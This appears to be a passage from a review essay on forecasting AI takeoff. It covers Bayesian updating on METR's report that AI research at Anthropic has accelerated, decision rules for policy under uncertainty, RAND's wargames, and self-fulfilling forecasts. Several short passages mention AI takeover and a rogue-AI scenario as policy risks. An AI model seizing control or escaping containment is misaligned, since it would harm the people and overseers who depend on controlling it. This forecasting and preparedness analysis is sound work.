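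Self-reports of uplift may be more useful as a series than individually. If people always claim twice their real uplift, reports of 2, 4 and 12 correspond to real values of 1, 2 and 6, which grow at the same rate. This works only if each survey asks similar people the same question, and if people don't exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

### Allowing for a false alarm

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how far a report like METR's should move a forecast. They multiply their previous odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

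Suppose a forecaster gave SAR a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then learned that Anthropic's pace had doubled. They think a doubling by now had a 30 percent chance of happening if SAR is that close, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.02, or 15, so the odds of SAR arriving by then rise from 1:4 to 15:4, a probability of about 79 percent.

But the forecaster has seen only a report that the pace doubled. Suppose such a report would appear 95 percent of the time if the doubling were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, perhaps because the analysts chose a slow period as their baseline. The probability of the report is then

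- 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.355 if SAR is close
- 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.117 if it isn't

The likelihood ratio falls from 15 to about 3, and the probability of SAR rises only to 43 percent. Even if one account made a doubling certain and the other made it impossible, a report with these error rates could multiply the odds by at most 9.5 (0.95/0.10).

The 2 percent figure is also worth rechecking, because a doubling could have happened in several ways without SAR being close. Anthropic might have had more computing power for experiments, found a new training method that works only once, or trained a much larger model. Someone who lists these possibilities may decide that a doubling had a 10 percent chance without SAR being close. With the same error rates, the probability of SAR then rises to 32 percent.

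The forecaster should apply the ratio only once. Cotra's post and the project's new forecast both rely largely on METR's report, so someone who raises their probability after reading each of the three counts much of the same evidence three times.

### Deciding in advance what would count

These likelihoods are easier to choose fairly before seeing the evidence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed what would change his mind. If AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, he would expect AI sooner, and if it only doubled or grew less, he would expect it later. He also wanted better data on coding uplift, and said he would at least update his model's settings once there was a reliable trend. The revenue test is useful because it could move his forecast in either direction. It would be more useful if he had said by how many months, and what he would do if revenue tripled.

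Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a more exact condition. Its author thought a fourfold gain very unlikely but promised to "radically shorten" their timelines if they came to believe in one. The post defines such a gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Under that definition, nobody can later count a fourfold rise in lines of code as meeting the condition.

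A precise threshold can still fail if the measurement is rough. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

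METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Arguing over whether the acceleration factor is 1.97 or 2 is not very informative when the true figure could be 1.3 or 3. A better rule would be to act once the probability that the factor exceeds 2 reaches a set level, such as 30 percent.

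### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

Forecasters who expect next month's news to raise their forecast on average should raise it now rather than wait. Their current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

In the example with a likelihood ratio of 3, the forecaster should have expected a report like METR's with a probability of 16.5 percent. If it appeared, they would move to 43.1 percent. If it didn't, they would have to fall to 15.4 percent, because

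0.165 × 43.1 + 0.835 × 15.4 ≈ 20

Few people revise their forecasts after a few months of ordinary progress, which attract much less attention than a report of dramatic acceleration. A forecaster who raises their estimate after such reports but doesn't lower it after ordinary progress will drift towards the more exciting story, even if each increase is reasonable.

A forecast should already include the average change the forecaster expects to make to it later. Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025. He had private information that pointed to earlier dates, planned to return to it within a few months, and expected to shorten his timelines somewhat when he did. He should have immediately shifted his forecast by the average change he expected. A forecaster can think a small move in one direction is more likely than not without breaking the rule, but only if a less likely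 move in the other direction would be large enough to balance it.

Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. He thinks people who revised their forecasts sharply in November were mostly making up for not revising them earlier. Todd found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow. A forecaster who keeps making errors in the same direction should correct for them before the next surprise, while allowing for the chance that the pattern will end.

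The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as SAR by the end of 2027, not to a median date. Each year that passes without the milestone rules out the earliest dates in the forecast, so the median tends to move later if there is no other news.

Forecasters can also check whether they change their minds too much. If a consistent forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all the changes, including the final move to 0 or 1 when the question resolves, add up to p(1 − p) on average. From 50 percent, that is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50 percent to 20, back to 50, down to 20 and up to 50 again before the event happens has a total of 4 × 0.3² + 0.5², or 0.61. One total like that could be bad luck. If the totals are higher than p(1 − p) on average across many questions, the forecaster is probably reacting too strongly to the latest news.

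### Reactions in November 2026

Some prominent forecasters have changed their views substantially. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano had long argued for a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky, so his alarm is harder to attribute to a preference for dramatic stories. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. These statements concern different events, and neither is a forecast of SAR.

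Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people often run together. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. For that to happen, each link in a loop has to be strong enough:

- **From ability to labour.** A moderate rise in AI's ability has recently brought a large rise in useful research labour. This link is much stronger than he had thought.
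- **From labour to research effort.** Extra labour has roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of experiments. He thinks this rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but not ones that appear later.
- **From research effort to ability.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so effort may bring larger gains than he had thought.

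In a revised version a few days later, Davidson added that the case for earlier automation depends on taking METR's report at face value.

In an explainer, Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed the findings in METR's report, but he later became less comfortable with his position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often expect the difficulty to come afterwards, when AI has to master fields where data are hard to collect, so the report gives them no reason to change their minds about that step.

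He also thinks Anthropic's growing supply of computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is a different use of the same chips. If he is right, Davidson's second link is weaker than it looks, because labour was not the only input that increased.

The forecaster from the earlier example can include this disagreement in their numbers. Suppose they had given Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 40 percent chance of arriving within a year of SAR. Before the report, their chance that SAR would arrive by the end of 2027 and TED-AI would follow within a year was 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. If they follow Tadepalli and leave the 40 percent alone, this combined chance rises to 0.43 × 0.4, or 17 percent. If they follow Davidson and raise the 40 percent to 50, it rises to about 22 percent. Either way, it more than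 doubles but stays well below half.

Mowshowitz welcomed the move towards earlier dates but worried that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility. He gives SAR a little under a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if, with no slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Small errors in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can change the forecast date substantially. Lifland and colleagues, who expect SAR in 2027, give TED-AI only a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, and superintelligence requires more capability than TED-AI.

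## Making decisions without settling on one takeoff story

Governments, funders and AI companies have to set next year's budgets while well-informed people still disagree about whether superintelligence is one year or decades away. They can choose a policy without deciding who is right, but they have to compare how each policy would turn out in each future, and the rule they use to make that comparison can change which policy they choose.

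### Three policies and three rules

Suppose a government is considering three policies. Under an emergency programme, it would restrict the largest training runs and move most of its technical staff to AI security within months. Under a steady build-up, it would hire evaluators and expand monitoring year by year. Under a policy of waiting, it would act only after AI had visibly affected the economy. The table gives made-up scores, from 0 to 100, for how well things would turn out. The highest score is for a fast takeoff because a country that was ready for one would get the benefits sooner.

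| Policy | Fast takeoff (10% likely) | Moderate (20%) | Slow (70%) | Expected value | Largest regret | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 100 | 60 | 30 | 43 | **50** | 30 |
| Steady build-up | 40 | 70 | 65 | 63.5 | 60 | **40** |
| Wait | 0 | 55 | 80 | **67** | 100 | 0 |

A policy's expected value is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each future. Waiting has the highest expected value, 67 (0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 55 + 0.7 × 80). Choosing a policy by expected value assumes that the probabilities are roughly right and that a good result in one future can make up for a disaster in another.

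The government doesn't need exact probabilities to choose a policy. If the probability of a moderate takeoff stays at 20 percent, waiting is best while the probability of a fast takeoff is below about 16 percent. The steady build-up is best between about 16 and 32 percent, and the emergency programme is best above that. A vivid story that raised the government's estimate for a fast takeoff from 10 to 35 percent would therefore move the government straight from waiting to the emergency programme.

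Minimax regret does not require probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score available in that future. In a fast takeoff, the steady build-up scores 40 and the emergency programme scores 100, so the steady build-up's regret is 60. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest, which is the emergency programme.

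Under this rule, a far-fetched future in the table counts as much as a likely one. Leaving out probabilities therefore doesn't protect against narrative bias, because anyone who adds an extreme story to the table can change the result. The choice also depends on which policies are listed. Suppose somebody adds a subsidy for AI companies that scores 95 in a slow takeoff and 0 in the others. The emergency programme's largest regret rises to 65, and the steady build-up becomes the best choice, even though nobody would choose the subsidy.

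Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, is a method for choosing a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. If the lowest acceptable score is 40, only the steady build-up qualifies. The government has to know the lowest score it can tolerate, because no policy would qualify at 45 and two would at 30.

In practice, analysts test a policy against hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. Here the steady build-up does worst in a fast takeoff. The government could add a plan to expand quickly if warning signs appeared, which might change the scores to 70, 67 and 62. The revised policy would have the smallest regret (30) and the highest minimum score. Its expected value would be about 3 points below that of waiting, but would be higher if the probability of a fast takeoff were above 14 percent.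 The score of 70 depends on someone noticing the warning signs in time.

### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues also favour actions that are useful in many futures, such as building technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI. They describe a problem with how governments implicitly score policies. If AI arrives early and a government hasn't prepared, everyone will see the failure. The harm from preparing too early is harder to see, because nobody can count the research that scientists never began or the companies that never opened. A vivid story can therefore distort how governments score policies, as well as the estimated probabilities of different futures.

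One recommendation is for planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think agencies should prepare for short AI timelines in the same way. This works well for contingency plans, which are cheap, but less well for an emergency programme, which may be a good idea if the probability of short timelines is 35 percent and a bad one if it is 10 percent.

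They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. An official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell whether any available policy would change that chance. It would be more useful to know the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by 2030 with and without an agreement to limit training runs.

Finally, they want people independent of AI companies to test influential forecasting models by replicating them, varying their assumptions and constructing scenarios in which the models fail. The *AI 2027* timelines model received much of this scrutiny only after publication, from titotal.

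Language models (first GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, later Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the review's text. The human researchers directed the work, revised the drafts and checked every reference. They report correcting misattributed quotations and citations of papers that didn't exist. They noticed no consistent slant in the errors, though they watched for blind spots the models might share.

### Triggers for reassessment

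Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable events that would make planners reassess their assumptions. But they warn against trip wires that set off a fixed response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone has dramatically changed policy.

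That history is also a reason to commit to more than a vague reassessment. A government could decide in advance who will meet, how soon after the trigger, and which prepared options they must accept or reject in writing, while leaving the choice among those options open.

Each policy should have a trigger that suits it. Security measures should depend on what AI can do in tests before release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for displaced workers can wait for effects on jobs, but governments need years to set up the programmes that would deliver it.

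The review's two warning signs are AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would trigger a reassessment.

AI has met the first, at least for software with clear requirements. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an AI rebuilds a whole program without internet access or the original source code. Its version must give exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of them hidden from the AI. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests.

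The original programs are public, so the models had probably seen them in training. But memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, because the models also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they apparently had. A more important limitation is that a finished program gives the models an exact target, whereas engineers on most long projects also have to work out what to build.

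AI probably hasn't met the second trigger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts the company's current figure at about half of what the trigger requires. That figure also covers only Anthropic, while the trigger refers to AI research in general.

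A looser definition would give a different answer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, but code is only part of research. In September, METR (2026) tentatively judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, which is a much higher bar than automating half. Anyone who adopts this trigger should first define "substantially automated".

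Because either trigger is enough, planners who use RAND's examples should already be reassessing any plan that relies on a long timeline.

Someone with access to the evidence also has to judge whether a trigger has been met. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while she thought it already had. Outsiders could not determine whether it had because parts of METR's report were redacted. A government that wants to use such a threshold should arrange access to the private figures beforehand.

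### What the Day After exercises found

Governments can rehearse their prepared options to find out whether they work. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations run for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In the format it describes, participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of the president's most senior security advisers, and recommend a response to a development in AI.

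In the exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those who thought AGI would give its first developer an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. The exercise showed that officials lack an agreed definition of AGI and a fast procedure for responding, both of which they could establish before a crisis.

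Other scenarios exposed gaps in information and planning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports three priorities: rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring proliferation, improving early warning of biological threats and strengthening intelligence, and provides playbooks for using these capabilities. Better monitoring and analysis would help in more than one of these crises, so a government can invest in them without predicting which crisis will happen.

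The exercises can't provide the probability of a crisis. Girven, a co-author of the Viral Uplift report, describes their goal as preparedness, not prediction. The chance of a disaster can be written as

P(crisis) × P(the response fails, given a crisis)

An exercise gives some evidence about the second factor, though real officials may behave differently from players. It gives none about the first, because the organisers wrote the crisis into the scenario. If 90 out of 100 groups failed to contain a rogue AI, that would be a good reason to improve the plan, but not to think a rogue AI is more likely.

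Participants may still come away thinking so, given that a few hours with one scenario changed the judgements of the transport experts Phadnis and colleagues studied. Participants should write down their probabilities before the exercise and change them afterwards only if they have learned something about the world outside the game.

CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the country's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The report urges governments to address the most challenging scenarios immediately, partly because they are increasingly plausible. That may well be true, but it needs evidence from outside the exercise.

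### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can influence the event it describes. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the established example. Sarma and colleagues explain that the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

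Ngo and Marcus think stories about an AI race have a similar effect, but this is disputed. A government that believes its rival won't slow down has a reason to speed up, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. The Two Moonshots exercise fits the first half of this argument, since the participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action. But it doesn't show that they got this belief from a story.

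A frightening forecast could also have the opposite effect and help to prevent what it describes. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues followed their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 with a call for AI companies to pause or substantially slow development. Chip makers all wanted the outcome that Moore's law predicted, but there is no such agreement about takeoff.

This influence makes it hard to state a single probability. Suppose a fast takeoff is 40 percent likely if governments do nothing and 10 percent likely if they intervene, and that the chance that they intervene equals the probability of a fast takeoff that forecasters publish. If forecasters publish 40 percent, the true chance becomes 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10, or 28 percent. The only figure that stays correct after publication is about 31 percent. Forecasters can mostly avoid this problem by publishing the two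 conditional figures, which are also more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene.

### If takeoff is a year away

There may not be enough time to prepare for several futures. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AI arrives within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. A government that spent 2027 recruiting experts and holding workshops might have nothing ready when it needed to act. A government could also argue for betting on a fast takeoff, because it would have years to correct a poor response to a slow one.

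Mowshowitz takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, but also if it fails with no fallback when the crucial events take longer. An emergency programme could use up its money and public support in a year, then leave the government with less capacity than a steady build-up would have.

The next table applies this test to four possible actions.

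| Action | If takeoff is a year away | If takeoff is ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| Write a response plan and name who can activate it | Useful within weeks | Useful if officials keep revising it |
| Give outside evaluators access to unreleased models | Gives the government earlier warning | Builds a record for testing forecasts |
| Train several hundred new evaluators | Mostly too late | Gives the government lasting expertise |
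| Halt the largest training runs | Buys time for safety work | Delays benefits for years if nobody reviews it |

The objection is right about the order of work. A government that takes short timelines seriously should start with the first two actions, since both help quickly and stay useful. It should also begin some training now, because training can't be rushed later, though it doesn't have to divide its money equally between futures. Any halt should have an expiry date, so that the government can renew it if progress is dangerously fast and let it lapse if not.
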